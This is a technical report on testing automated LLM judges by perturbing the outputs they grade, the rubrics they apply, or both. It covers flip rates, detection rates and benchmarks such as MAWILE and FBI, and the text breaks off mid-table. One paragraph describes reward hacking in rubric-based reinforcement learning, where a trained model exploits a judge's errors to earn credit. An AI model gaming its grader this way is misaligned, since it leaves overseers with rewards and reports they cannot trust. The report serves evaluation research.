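# Testing Automated Judges by Changing the Outputs They Grade, the Rubrics They Apply, or Both

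## What an automated judge is and what a robustness test changes

An automated judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because ordinary software cannot check a medical answer or a reply to a customer. The practice took hold in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions. Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Judges now grade many other kinds of work, often against a rubric, a written statement of what a good output must do.

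A robustness test checks how a small, deliberate change (a perturbation) to the judge's input affects its verdict. Some perturbations should change the verdict and others should not. One family of tests changes the graded output, and another changes only the rubric.

### From a rubric to a verdict

A judge works from a task, an output and a rubric. A prompt combines them and tells the model how to answer. The model writes a response, and a short program extracts the verdict. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, or, in pairwise judging, a choice between two outputs. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), many recent benchmarks have the judge pass or fail each criterion separately, so that it need not calibrate a numeric scale. The output can also be the transcript of an agent, a model that takes actions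 such as running code or filling in forms.

An invented case will serve from here on. An electronics shop runs a help assistant. A customer writes that she bought headphones twelve days ago and has opened the box, and asks whether she can return them. The shop's policy, which the assistant can read, allows returns of electronics within 30 days with a receipt and charges $5 for opened items. The assistant replies:

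> Yes, you can. We take electronics back within 30 days of purchase, so bring us the headphones and your receipt. Because you have opened the box, we will keep $5 of the refund.

The judge receives the customer's message, the policy, the reply and this rubric:

> Pass the reply only if it meets all three criteria.
> 1. It states the correct number of days for a return.
> 2. It mentions the fee for opened items.
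> 3. It promises nothing that the policy does not offer.

The correct verdict is a pass. A different rubric might ask for a "helpful, factual and clear" reply. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rubric that vague can lead to a high score for a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return window. It treats one model with two rubrics as two different evaluators. We can write the verdict as J(y, r), where y is the output, r is the rubric, and J stands for everything else: the model, its settings, the prompt and the task. A robustness test changes y or r and keeps J fixed.

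### What an unstable judge costs

Automated judges are most visible in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models. HarmBench, for instance, sends a model 400 harmful requests, and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to grade the same responses with the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, but several in the middle changed order. A choice between those middle models on safety grounds would therefore have depended partly on the wording of the judge prompt, which benchmark reports often treat as a technical detail.

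Companies also use judges to monitor live products. In a survey of teams that run AI agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 52% used a judge, often alongside human checks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a typical setup that scores each interaction and alerts staff when the average falls. The average can fall because the product got worse, or because the company that supplies the judge's model updated it without notice. A team that guesses wrong either rolls back a product that was working or leaves a real fault in place. Checking the judge against human labels helps only if the statistics are sound. Li simulated the common practice of repeating a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed, because each repeated test is another chance for a false positive.

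When a judge is used in training, the model being trained adapts to it. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of met criteria becomes the reward. Training therefore reinforces any mistake the judge makes in the model's favour. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the criteria that the judge newly credited as training went on, and had three frontier models re-grade them. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, as the judge of medical answers, all three re-graders rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Training had the unintended effect of giving the judge outputs unlike the ones on which people had first checked it, which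 an output perturbation does deliberately.

### Why agreement with human graders is not enough

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people grade a sample of outputs and measure how often the judge agrees with them. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, is a careful example. Four professional planners graded a sample that came to 190 verdicts on single rubric items. The developers would accept a judge only if its chance-corrected agreement with the majority of planners was at least as high as the planners' agreement with one another. The winning judge scored 0.54, against 0.43 among the planners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers then used that judge, unchanged, to grade everything else.

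That is good evidence about those outputs under that rubric, but it doesn't show how the judge reached its verdicts. Suppose the shop has people grade fifty replies, and every reply that gives a number of days happens to give the right one. A judge that passes any reply with a number in it will agree with the human graders on criterion 1 exactly as often as a judge that compares the number with the policy. Only a reply with a wrong number would reveal the difference. A judge might also ignore the rubric and grade by a general notion of good service, and nobody would notice until the shop asked for something unusual.

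*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) also points out that a judge can track human ratings well overall and still change its verdict on individual items when someone rewords the instructions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small validation set gives limited assurance about how a judge will behave when formatting, phrasing or length varies. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement with people, which can happen in service even if the judge itself doesn't change, because new kinds of cases arrive. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that people label about 300 new items every week for this reason.

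In one experiment, a judge's verdict usually stayed the same when either the response or the criterion was reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. When a response written to satisfy a criterion was replaced with one written to violate it, the verdict reversed, as it should have, in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the response was kept and the criterion reversed, the verdict followed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. These figures are a poor guide to current judges. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the contrasting responses and criteria, so some of them may not have been real reversals. Even so, a judge this unresponsive could appear fairly accurate on a test set where most of the correct verdicts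 are the same.

### Four kinds of test

A perturbation is meaning-preserving if the correct verdict afterwards is the same as before, and meaning-changing if the correct verdict differs in a known direction. Either sort of change can apply to the output or to the rubric. For the headphones reply, which starts as a pass, the four combinations look like this:

| | Meaning-preserving | Meaning-changing |
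|---|---|---|
| **Output perturbation** (same rubric) | Set out the reply as a bulleted list with the same facts. Correct verdict: still a pass. | Change "30 days" to "60 days". Correct verdict: a fail. |
| **Rubric perturbation** (same output) | Move criterion 3 to the top of the list. Correct verdict: still a pass. | Add a fourth criterion: "It offers an exchange as an alternative." Correct verdict: a fail. |

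The two columns need to be read together, because a judge that passes every reply looks perfectly stable on the left, and one that fails every reply looks perfectly alert on the right. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) make this point about rubrics in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* A judge that ignores its rubric will pass every test that rewords the rubric, and only a change in what the rubric requires will reveal the problem.

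"Meaning" in these labels refers to the correct verdict, which depends on both the output and the rubric. Suppose the new fourth criterion were "It mentions the receipt". The rubric would be stricter, but this reply already mentions the receipt, so the correct verdict would still be a pass and the perturbation would count as meaning-preserving. The same edit would be meaning-changing for a reply that left out the receipt. Similarly, padding the reply with pleasantries is harmless under the rubric above but a fault under one that requires brevity. This dependence is one reason to use crossed designs, in which the judge grades every chosen output version under every chosen rubric version.

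In pairwise judging, swapping the order of the two outputs is another meaning-preserving test, because order doesn't affect which output is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in their comparison, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the outputs.

All of these tests keep the same model as judge, because changing the judge can change the scores. In *RubricEval* (2026), one set of responses scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. The gap narrowed to 12 points when the judges reasoned about one criterion at a time. In contrast, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in exam scores. But its rubrics contained the official answer, and reliability fell sharply when the researchers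 removed both the answer and the criteria. The choice of model probably matters most where the rubric leaves most to interpretation, as it does with open-ended work.

### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose the shop's assistant has written ten correct replies, and the judge passed each one on the first request. The tester sends each reply to the judge three more times: once with nothing changed, once with criterion 3 moved to the top of the rubric, and once with the original rubric but with "30 days" in the reply changed to "60 days". P means pass and F means fail.

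| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | |
| Identical request | P | P | F | P | P | P | F | P | P | P | 2 |
| Criterion 3 moved to the top | P | P | F | P | F | P | P | F | P | P | 3 |
| "30 days" altered to "60 days" | F | F | F | P | F | F | F | F | P | P | 7 |

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes after a perturbation. For the reordered rubric, it is 3 in 10, or 30%. But the judge also changed 2 verdicts in 10 when nothing had changed, which gives a repeat baseline of 20%. Weng and colleagues subtract this baseline from the flip rate to get the excess flip rate, which here is 10 percentage points, or one reply in 10.

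One reply to an altered request can't show that the alteration affected the verdict, because a judge's verdict can change even when the request is identical. If each verdict has a one-in-five chance of changing on an identical request, ten identical requests will produce three or more changes about 32% of the time. A baseline estimated from ten requests is also imprecise, since 2 changes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Chance would be a poor explanation for 300 changes in 1,000 requests against a baseline of 200 in 1,000. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gap using *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges. When they reordered a rubric on 250 items, 15.9% of the verdicts changed, compared with 4.0% on repeats.

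The detection rate is the share of meaning-changing perturbations that move the verdict in the right direction. The judge failed 7 of the 10 replies with the false return window, so the rate is 70%. Noise can inflate this rate. Replies 3 and 7 also failed on the identical request, so the judge may have caught the false return window in as few as five replies.

Real judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical requests, even when the tester fixes the model version and sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero. Ayyagari reran four judges ten times each, found flip rates from 0.13% to nearly 10%, with the changes concentrated on close calls, and recommends at least five reruns. In Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged 500 pairs of answers, and on average 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) differed between identical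 runs. Yorke's figure may be higher partly because the two competing models were almost evenly matched and many of the calls were close.

The overall score in Yorke's runs moved by only about one point, because verdict changes in the two directions nearly cancelled. Such changes are acceptable to a developer who wants to know which of two models is better on average, but not to someone who uses each verdict as a training label or to flag a response for safety review. The baseline rate of disagreement between identical runs also depends on the setup. It fell to 5.6% when Yorke asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning and with some other instructions removed, so a baseline borrowed from the original setup would have been far too high.

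Subtracting a judge's flip rate on identical requests from its flip rate after rewording can make a very noisy judge look robust. A judge that tosses a coin changes half its verdicts on identical requests and half after any rewording, so its excess flip rate is zero. A very noisy judge already disagrees with itself so often that a perturbation can add little further disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore run the judge on each item four times, twice under each of two wordings, and do not interpret the difference wherever the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of identical requests.

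## Choosing perturbations and stating the verdict each should produce

A count of changed verdicts means little unless the tester knows which verdicts ought to have changed. The first step is therefore to list the parts of the judge's input that could vary, choose some changes to each, and write down the correct verdict after every change. All of this happens before the judge runs. For the headphones reply, which starts as a pass, part of the list might look like this:

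| Part | Change | Expected verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Add "Thanks for getting in touch!" at the start | Pass | No criterion concerns greetings |
| Reply | Delete the sentence about the $5 | Fail | Criterion 2 requires the fee |
| Rubric | Reword criterion 2 as "It tells the customer about the charge for opened items" | Pass | The requirement is the same |
| Customer's message | Change "twelve days ago" to "forty days ago" | Fail | "Yes, you can" now promises a return that the policy rules out |
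| Judge's instructions | Ask for the verdict before the reasons instead of after | Pass | The criteria are the same |

Testers write down the expected verdicts before running the judge because they could explain away almost any result afterwards. If the judge fails the reply with the greeting, a tester who wrote down no expected verdict may decide that the greeting sounded insincere and the judge was right. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that they made a related mistake by setting two of their four accuracy thresholds when the accuracies were already visible, so they treat those checks as descriptive only.

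### Testing without an answer key

The method comes from software engineering, where it is often hard to know what a program's right output is. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running such a program again on a related input, chosen so that the two outputs must be related in a known way. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network, which is hard to check when the network is large. If every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester swaps the two ends and compares. Different distances prove that the program has a bug, but equal distances could both be wrong.

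Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to language software in *Beyond Accuracy* with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the estimated sentiment more positive. Neither kind of test requires labeled tweets. Google's commercial sentiment model of 2019 failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) later wrote both kinds as templates for large language models in *METAL*, one requiring equal outputs and the other different outputs.

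For a judge, an invariance test uses a meaning-preserving perturbation and a directional test uses a meaning-changing one. A directional expectation can be too weak. In CheckList, a model failed the negative-phrase test only if its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1, so a model that ignored the added phrase would pass. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses a similar rule in one test of a toxicity judge. The test adds belittling remarks to a neutral text and requires only that the toxicity score not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass. At least some expectations on the list must therefore require the verdict to change, such as from pass to fail.

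An invariance test cannot show that the original verdict was right. A judge that wrongly fails the headphones reply both with and without the added greeting still passes the test.

### The same edit under different rubrics

V(y, r) is the correct verdict on output y under rubric r. Changing y to y′ is meaning-preserving under r if V(y′, r) = V(y, r), and meaning-changing if V(y′, r) differs in a known direction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also sort edits by their effect on the correct verdict, and point out that an edit's size does not indicate that effect. A two-word change can make a scientific claim go beyond its evidence, and a paragraph can be completely rewritten without changing the correct verdict.

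Two published tests expect different results from typos. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in tweets and expected no change, because a typo doesn't alter how a customer feels about an airline. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, put spelling mistakes into long answers and expected a lower score, because they wanted to know whether judges notice bad writing. Each expectation was right for the criterion being tested. The same edit can also affect two criteria differently. In an example from Ludwick and Hsiao, adding relevant detail should lower the score for concision but raise the score for coverage if the detail fills a gap.

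A tester who works from a ready-made catalogue therefore has to check each entry against the rubric. MAWILE, Hassell and colleagues' tool, lists length changes as meaning-preserving. In their demonstration the rubric rewarded depth, and the planning model that proposes tests left length changes out, since a longer answer might deserve a higher score. The catalogue also lists changes in expressed confidence as harmless, but removing a hedge should change the verdict under the criterion that Chen and colleagues study, which is whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence.

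Ludwick and Hsiao's system, SANE, gives a model the definition of a criterion and some sample inputs, and the model works out which changes to make and how each should affect the score. They compared it with the Judge Reliability Harness of Dev and colleagues, which uses a fixed library of tests, on five criteria: faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. SANE produced 108 distinct kinds of test that suited the criterion, compared with seven from the library. It also found faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity, where the library found none. For faithfulness, they ranked 11 judge models by their results on each system's tests and compared the rankings with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for the harness. This is good evidence for fitting the tests to the criterion, though they compared rankings with human labels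 for only one of the five criteria.

If testers can't be sure that an edit is harmless, they can apply it to two outputs and have the judge compare them. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) do this in *reWordBench*, for instance by wrapping each output in quotation marks. The edit may make both outputs look worse, but the judge should still prefer the better one.

### How MAWILE organises a test

Hassell and colleagues describe a judge with a formula that separates the parts hidden inside J(y, r):

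z = κ(M(P, R, x, y))

Here x is the task given to the assistant and y is the output, or the two outputs in pairwise judging. P is the prompt that explains how to judge, and R is the rubric. M is the model with its settings, and κ is the code that turns the model's response into a verdict z. An audit changes P, R, x or y and keeps M and κ fixed.

MAWILE defines each kind of change as an "operator", which specifies which part to edit, which items it suits, how to make and check the edit, and what should then happen to the verdict. For example, one operator adds an unsupported claim to the output, which should lower the score. A separate model checks that the new claim is there. MAWILE uses this operator only on outputs that the judge passed or scored above the bottom of the scale, because the other verdicts can't get any lower. It doesn't use the operator in pairwise judging, because an answer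 that was much better than the other may still deserve to win with the unsupported claim added.

The built-in catalogue has 16 meaning-preserving operators and seven meaning-changing ones. Two of the 16 apply to the rubric, one by reordering the criteria and the other by rewording them. The seven meaning-changing operators all edit the task or the output, so none of them changes what the rubric requires. To test whether a judge ignores its rubric, a user has to write a custom operator that changes those requirements.

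MAWILE begins an audit by sending each original item to the judge several times. It takes the most common verdict, or the average score, as the starting point, so that a fluke on the first request doesn't skew every later comparison. The disagreement among the repeats serves as the repeat baseline. MAWILE then creates the variants, discards any that fail validation, and runs the judge on the rest.

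Hassell and colleagues tried this with three judges on three datasets. The judges scored MT-Bench conversations from 1 to 10, chose between two answers from web-searching agents in Search Arena, and marked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as correct or incorrect. A planning model set the operators for each dataset. The researchers then ran every test twice, once with variants written by Qwen 3.8 Max and once with variants by Kimi K3. The table gives percentages, with the Qwen figure first.

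| Dataset | Judge | Accuracy | Flips on repeats | Flips after meaning-preserving changes | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.0 / 53.6 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 5.7 | 62.9 / 65.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1 / 59.0 | 5.3 / 4.0 | 11.7 / 12.2 | 65.4 / 68.9 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 51.2 / 49.6 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 2.4 | 47.4 / 53.0 |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0 / 58.0 | 5.3 / 5.2 | 10.5 / 10.5 | none |
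| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.1 / 66.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 8.6 / 8.1 | none |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 / 53.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 13.8 | none |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.8 / 96.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 41.1 / 54.9 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.4 / 98.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 67.6 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 90.4 / 90.8 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 10.0 / 9.2 |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts on Search Arena, yet changed about one verdict in seven after edits that should have made no difference. Its low repeat baseline therefore did not show that it was robust. A strong preference for whichever answer comes first could produce this pattern, because identical requests would get identical verdicts, while swapping the answers would reverse many of them.

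On MT-Bench, Gemma's verdicts flipped least often of the three judges', but it also detected the fewest degraded outputs. A tester who looked only at flips would have picked it as the best judge.

The 15.9% flip rate for rubric reordering described earlier, against a baseline of 4.0%, comes from the run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged MT-Bench with variants written by Kimi K3. Reordering was the most disruptive meaning-preserving change in that run, even though shifts of up to one point on the ten-point scale did not count as flips. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 when only the order of the criteria changed. The same judge detected none of the outputs that broke a formatting requirement. The threshold for detection was also lower than for a flip, since any drop in score counted, so some of the detections may be noise.

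### Which parts other benchmarks change

Hassell and colleagues compare MAWILE with seven earlier systems, counting a part as changed only if the system itself makes controlled variants of it. Two of the seven have not appeared earlier in this report. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, which edits an answer, for example by adding a fake citation, or adds a line to the judge's instructions, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) has a model rewrite clinical notes at three levels, from a faithful rephrasing to a serious change of meaning, and checks that scores fall as the meaning changes more.

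| System | Described by | Task | Output | Judge's prompt | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Doddapaneni and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| CALM | Ye and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| reWordBench | Wu and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| JudgeSense | Bellibatlu and colleagues | no | no | yes | no |
| Judge Reliability Harness | Dev and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| EvalSense | Dejl and Pearson | no | yes | no | no |
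| MAWILE | Hassell and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The comparison lists the seventh earlier system, RobustJudge, as the only other one that changes the rubric, along with the prompt and the output. It omits studies that focus on the rubric, such as the one by Weng and colleagues, so rubric perturbations are more common than it suggests.

The papers on the six earlier systems in the table support most of these entries, but the JudgeSense entry depends on how the prompt is distinguished from the rubric. In one JudgeSense pair, "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge has no separate rubric and applies that question as its criterion, so rewording the prompt also rewords the rubric.

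FBI and EvalSense also ran their altered outputs under more than one set of judging instructions, to compare ways of using a judge. In FBI, some of these instructions included a rubric and others did not. A tester could use such data to see whether the effect of a damaged output depends on the instructions, which is what a crossed design is meant to test.

### When the perturbation is at fault

An unexpected verdict may result from a flawed variant rather than a mistake by the judge. Suppose a model paraphrases the headphones reply and changes "we will keep $5 of the refund" to "we will process your refund". The paraphrase no longer mentions the fee, so a judge is right to fail it. Or suppose the tester asks for a version without the fee, and the model deletes the amount but leaves "we charge a fee for opened items". That reply still meets criterion 2, so a judge is right to pass it.

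Mistakes like these distort both measures. If 5 of 100 paraphrases have lost a required fact, a perfect judge will show a flip rate of 5%, while a judge that passes everything will show 0% and look better. If 20 of 100 "degraded" replies still deserve to pass, the perfect judge will have a detection rate of only 80%. Ye and colleagues also warn that a variant can be too slight to test anything.

Ludwick and Hsiao check three things separately. They ask whether the planned change suits the criterion, whether the new text really contains the change, and whether the expected result holds for that particular text. A variant counts as valid only if the answer is yes each time, so the chance of a valid variant is a product:

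P(valid) = P(plan suits criterion) × P(text contains change, given a suitable plan) × P(expected result holds, given both)

If each of the three stages succeeds 90% of the time, only 73% of the variants are valid. Ludwick and Hsiao keep a kind of test only if most of the variants sampled from it are valid, and then use only the valid variants.

Models usually do this checking, and a validator may share the generator's errors. A model that treats "a month" as equivalent to "30 days" will write that paraphrase and then approve it, although criterion 1 requires the number of days. Using a different model as the validator reduces this risk. Dev and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check variants written by GPT-4o mini. When Gemini returned safety errors, however, they used GPT-4o mini instead, so the same model wrote and checked those variants.

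The models that Bellibatlu and colleagues used as validators unanimously rated the reworded instructions as equivalent, but they had consulted the program that generated the pairs instead of judging the wording. The researchers called this circular and disregarded the result. They had reason to be careful because they had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark. Among other faults, one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was.

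Chen and colleagues use three separate families of models to write, check and judge the variants, but have people decide the expected verdict. They include an edit in their set of meaning-changing tests only if the human annotators' agreement on its direction is at least 0.75. They argue that if a model decided which edits ought to change the verdict, the experiment would be testing a model against itself.

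Human review also catches variants that never received the intended change. Doddapaneni and colleagues had people check every fault that GPT-4 Turbo was meant to introduce, and found that the model sometimes described an error in its explanation without putting it in the answer. When an answer had been changed but deserved no penalty, they moved it to a group whose score should stay the same. Long agent transcripts seem to need the most attention. When Dev and colleagues used a model to make 16 transcripts worse, human reviewers had to edit 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training interfered. They had to edit only 2 of the 16 transcripts that the model had tried to improve.

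In MAWILE, the detection rate still depended substantially on the generator after validation. Replacing Qwen with Kimi changed it by 7.5 points on average, and raised it by 19 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K. The judge and the operators were the same, so most of that rise presumably came from the variants. Kimi may have written more obvious faults, or fewer that left the solution correct. The flip rate after meaning-preserving changes differed by only 0.5 points on average, which is probably noise, since accuracy on the original items, which the generator doesn't affect, differed by 1.3 points on average. The three judges ranked in the same order by detection rate under both generators. Testers comparing judges should therefore give them all the same variants, and a detection rate from one generator is a poor benchmark for a judge tested with another.

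## Making outputs worse to see whether the judge notices

The most direct way to test a judge is to add a known fault to a good output, such as the false 60-day return window in the headphones reply, and count how often the judge rates the faulty version below the original under the same rubric. The label-flip tests in the Judge Reliability Harness follow the same principle.

The tester can have the judge grade each version in a separate request and check whether the faulty one gets the lower score. The tester can also show the judge both versions side by side and have it choose the better one. A third option is to give the judge the original, labelled as the correct answer, and have it grade the faulty version against that, in which case it should withhold full marks. Grading the versions separately is the hardest for the judge, which has only the policy to check the wrong number against.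 It is also the closest to ordinary use, since a shop that already had a correct reply would send it.

A high detection rate means little if the judge also fails many good outputs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the transcripts of agents and showed a judge with 14 billion parameters only the request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault left that reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It can't have detected anything, because its input was the same as for the clean runs. It was simply flagging clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting paired discrimination instead:

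Δ = (share of faulty versions flagged) − (share of their originals flagged)

A judge that fails 80 of 100 faulty replies and 30 of the 100 originals has a Δ of 0.5. A judge that fails every faulty reply and no originals scores 1, and one that fails both at the same rate scores 0.

### What FBI found in 2024

FBI, the benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues, applied this test to 2,400 altered answers. Of these, 1,884 contain a fault from one of 22 categories, and 516 contain a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. The faults fall into four groups: writing, facts, following instructions, and reasoning. The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade. On average, the judges missed more than half of the faults.

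The table shows the percentage of faults that GPT-4-Turbo missed under four of the grading methods. The last column gives the percentage of harmless changes that affected its verdict.

| Grading method | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no rubric | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| Alone, with a rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| Side by side, with detailed rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 28 |
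| Against a reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |

GPT-4-Turbo caught some types of fault far more often than others. Grading one answer at a time without a rubric, it lowered its score for 82 of 91 incoherent answers and 112 of 149 answers with a calculation error, but for only 20 of 100 with spelling mistakes and 18 of 71 with events in the wrong order. It did worst on answers that made unwarranted assumptions about the request, catching 12 of 81. When it compared those answers with the originals under detailed rules, it preferred the faulty one in 65 of 81 cases. Perhaps the extra assumptions made those answers look more thorough.

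Giving GPT-4-Turbo a rubric seems mainly to have made it less ready to change its score for any reason. Its overall detection rate fell from 51% to 33%, perhaps partly because the three-point scale that came with the rubric leaves little room to deduct for a small fault, although widening the scale to five points helped only slightly. But the judge also became much steadier on harmless changes. For factual faults, detection minus the rate on harmless changes is 17 points without the rubric (46 − 29) and 23 points with it (27 − 4). By this measure, the judge also did better with the rubric on reasoning and, narrowly, on instructions, and worse only on writing. The comparison is rough because the harmless changes were not matched to the faults one for one.

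The results with a reference need a similar correction, because any score below full marks counted as detecting the fault, so a judge that almost never gives full marks looks excellent. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to at most 5% of the faulty answers in any group, but also to only 13% of the harmless variants. The reference did more than make GPT-4-Turbo stricter, since that judge withheld full marks from 89% of answers with factual faults and 37% of harmless variants, a gap of 52 points.

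Doddapaneni and colleagues also checked whether the judge mentioned the faults it didn't penalise. They had another model read GPT-4-Turbo's explanations for the 904 faults that GPT-4-Turbo didn't penalise when grading alone without a rubric. Only 140 of the explanations, about 15%, reported an error, so in most cases the judge either didn't detect the fault or left it out of its explanation.

### How far the scores fall

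FBI counts the pairs in which the verdict got worse. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, instead tested whether a judge's scores fall across a whole set of texts. They damaged summaries, stories, answers and translations at three levels: characters (typos and deletions), words (invented names and bad grammar) and, where the texts were long enough, sentences (reordering them or writing a wrong ending). The judge graded each version alone. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score changes by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the rises. The test gives a p-value, the probability of drops at least this consistent if the damage had no effect, which they convert into a "discernment score":

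D = log₀.₀₅(p)

A p-value of 0.05 gives D = 1, which the researchers use as the threshold for statistical significance, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives D = 2. When a judge scores several qualities, such as fluency and relevance, the researchers combine the p-values. They can give more weight to the qualities that ten experts thought each kind of damage should affect most, so a judge gets less credit if it responds to bad grammar by lowering the relevance score.

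This method compares each judge only with itself, so a generally harsh judge is at no disadvantage. But D measures how sure we can be that scores tend to fall, not how many faults the judge catches. Suppose a judge lowers its score by one point for 20 of 200 damaged texts, raises it by one point for 2, and leaves the other 178 unchanged. The usual form of the test ignores unchanged scores, so D is above 3 even though the judge missed 90% of the faults. Testing the same judge on more texts would raise D further.

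In the 2026 workshop paper *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu measured how scores fall as more of an answer's sentences are altered. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones. Some answers were to medical questions, graded with HealthBench's rubrics, and others were to more general requests, graded with those of a benchmark called WildBench. For reversed sentences, the slope of the score against the share of sentences altered was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If both the score and the share run from 0 to 1, reversing another tenth of the sentences lowers the score by about 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.055 on WildBench. The steeper slope doesn't show that WildBench has the better judge, because the questions and rubrics also differ.

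Irrelevant additions lowered scores much less than reversed sentences did. They often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. At the slope above, a HealthBench answer that started at 0.40 would lose a quarter of its score once about 26% of its sentences were reversed.

HealthBench's scoring formula explains much of this. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the score as the sum of the points for every criterion the answer triggers, divided by the total of the positive points. Points are positive for desirable content and negative for undesirable content. About 76% of the criteria check that something is present, and only 22.5% check that something is absent. Irrelevant sentences leave the required content in place, so they don't lower the score unless they trigger a penalty.

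Suppose the shop gave replies 5 points for the correct number of days and 3 for mentioning the fee, and deducted 4 for a promise outside the policy. The original headphones reply scores 8/8, and it still does with three added sentences on the history of headphones. If the reply instead says "We do not take electronics back within 30 days", it loses the 5 points and scores 3/8. The description of the study in *RubricRobustness* presents the weak response to padding as a failure of the grader. But a judge that gave the padded reply 8/8 would be applying the shop's rubric correctly, and the shop would need another criterion to penalize padding.

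### Faults that no criterion covers

A faulty output can keep its score because the judge overlooked the fault or because the rubric has no criterion that the fault breaks. The remedies differ, since a better judge model can't be expected to enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Under the original three-criterion rubric, the tester can sort the faults in advance:

| Change to the headphones reply | Criterion broken | Correct verdict under the rubric | If the judge passes it |
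|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" becomes "60 days" | 1 and 3 | Fail | The judge missed the fault |
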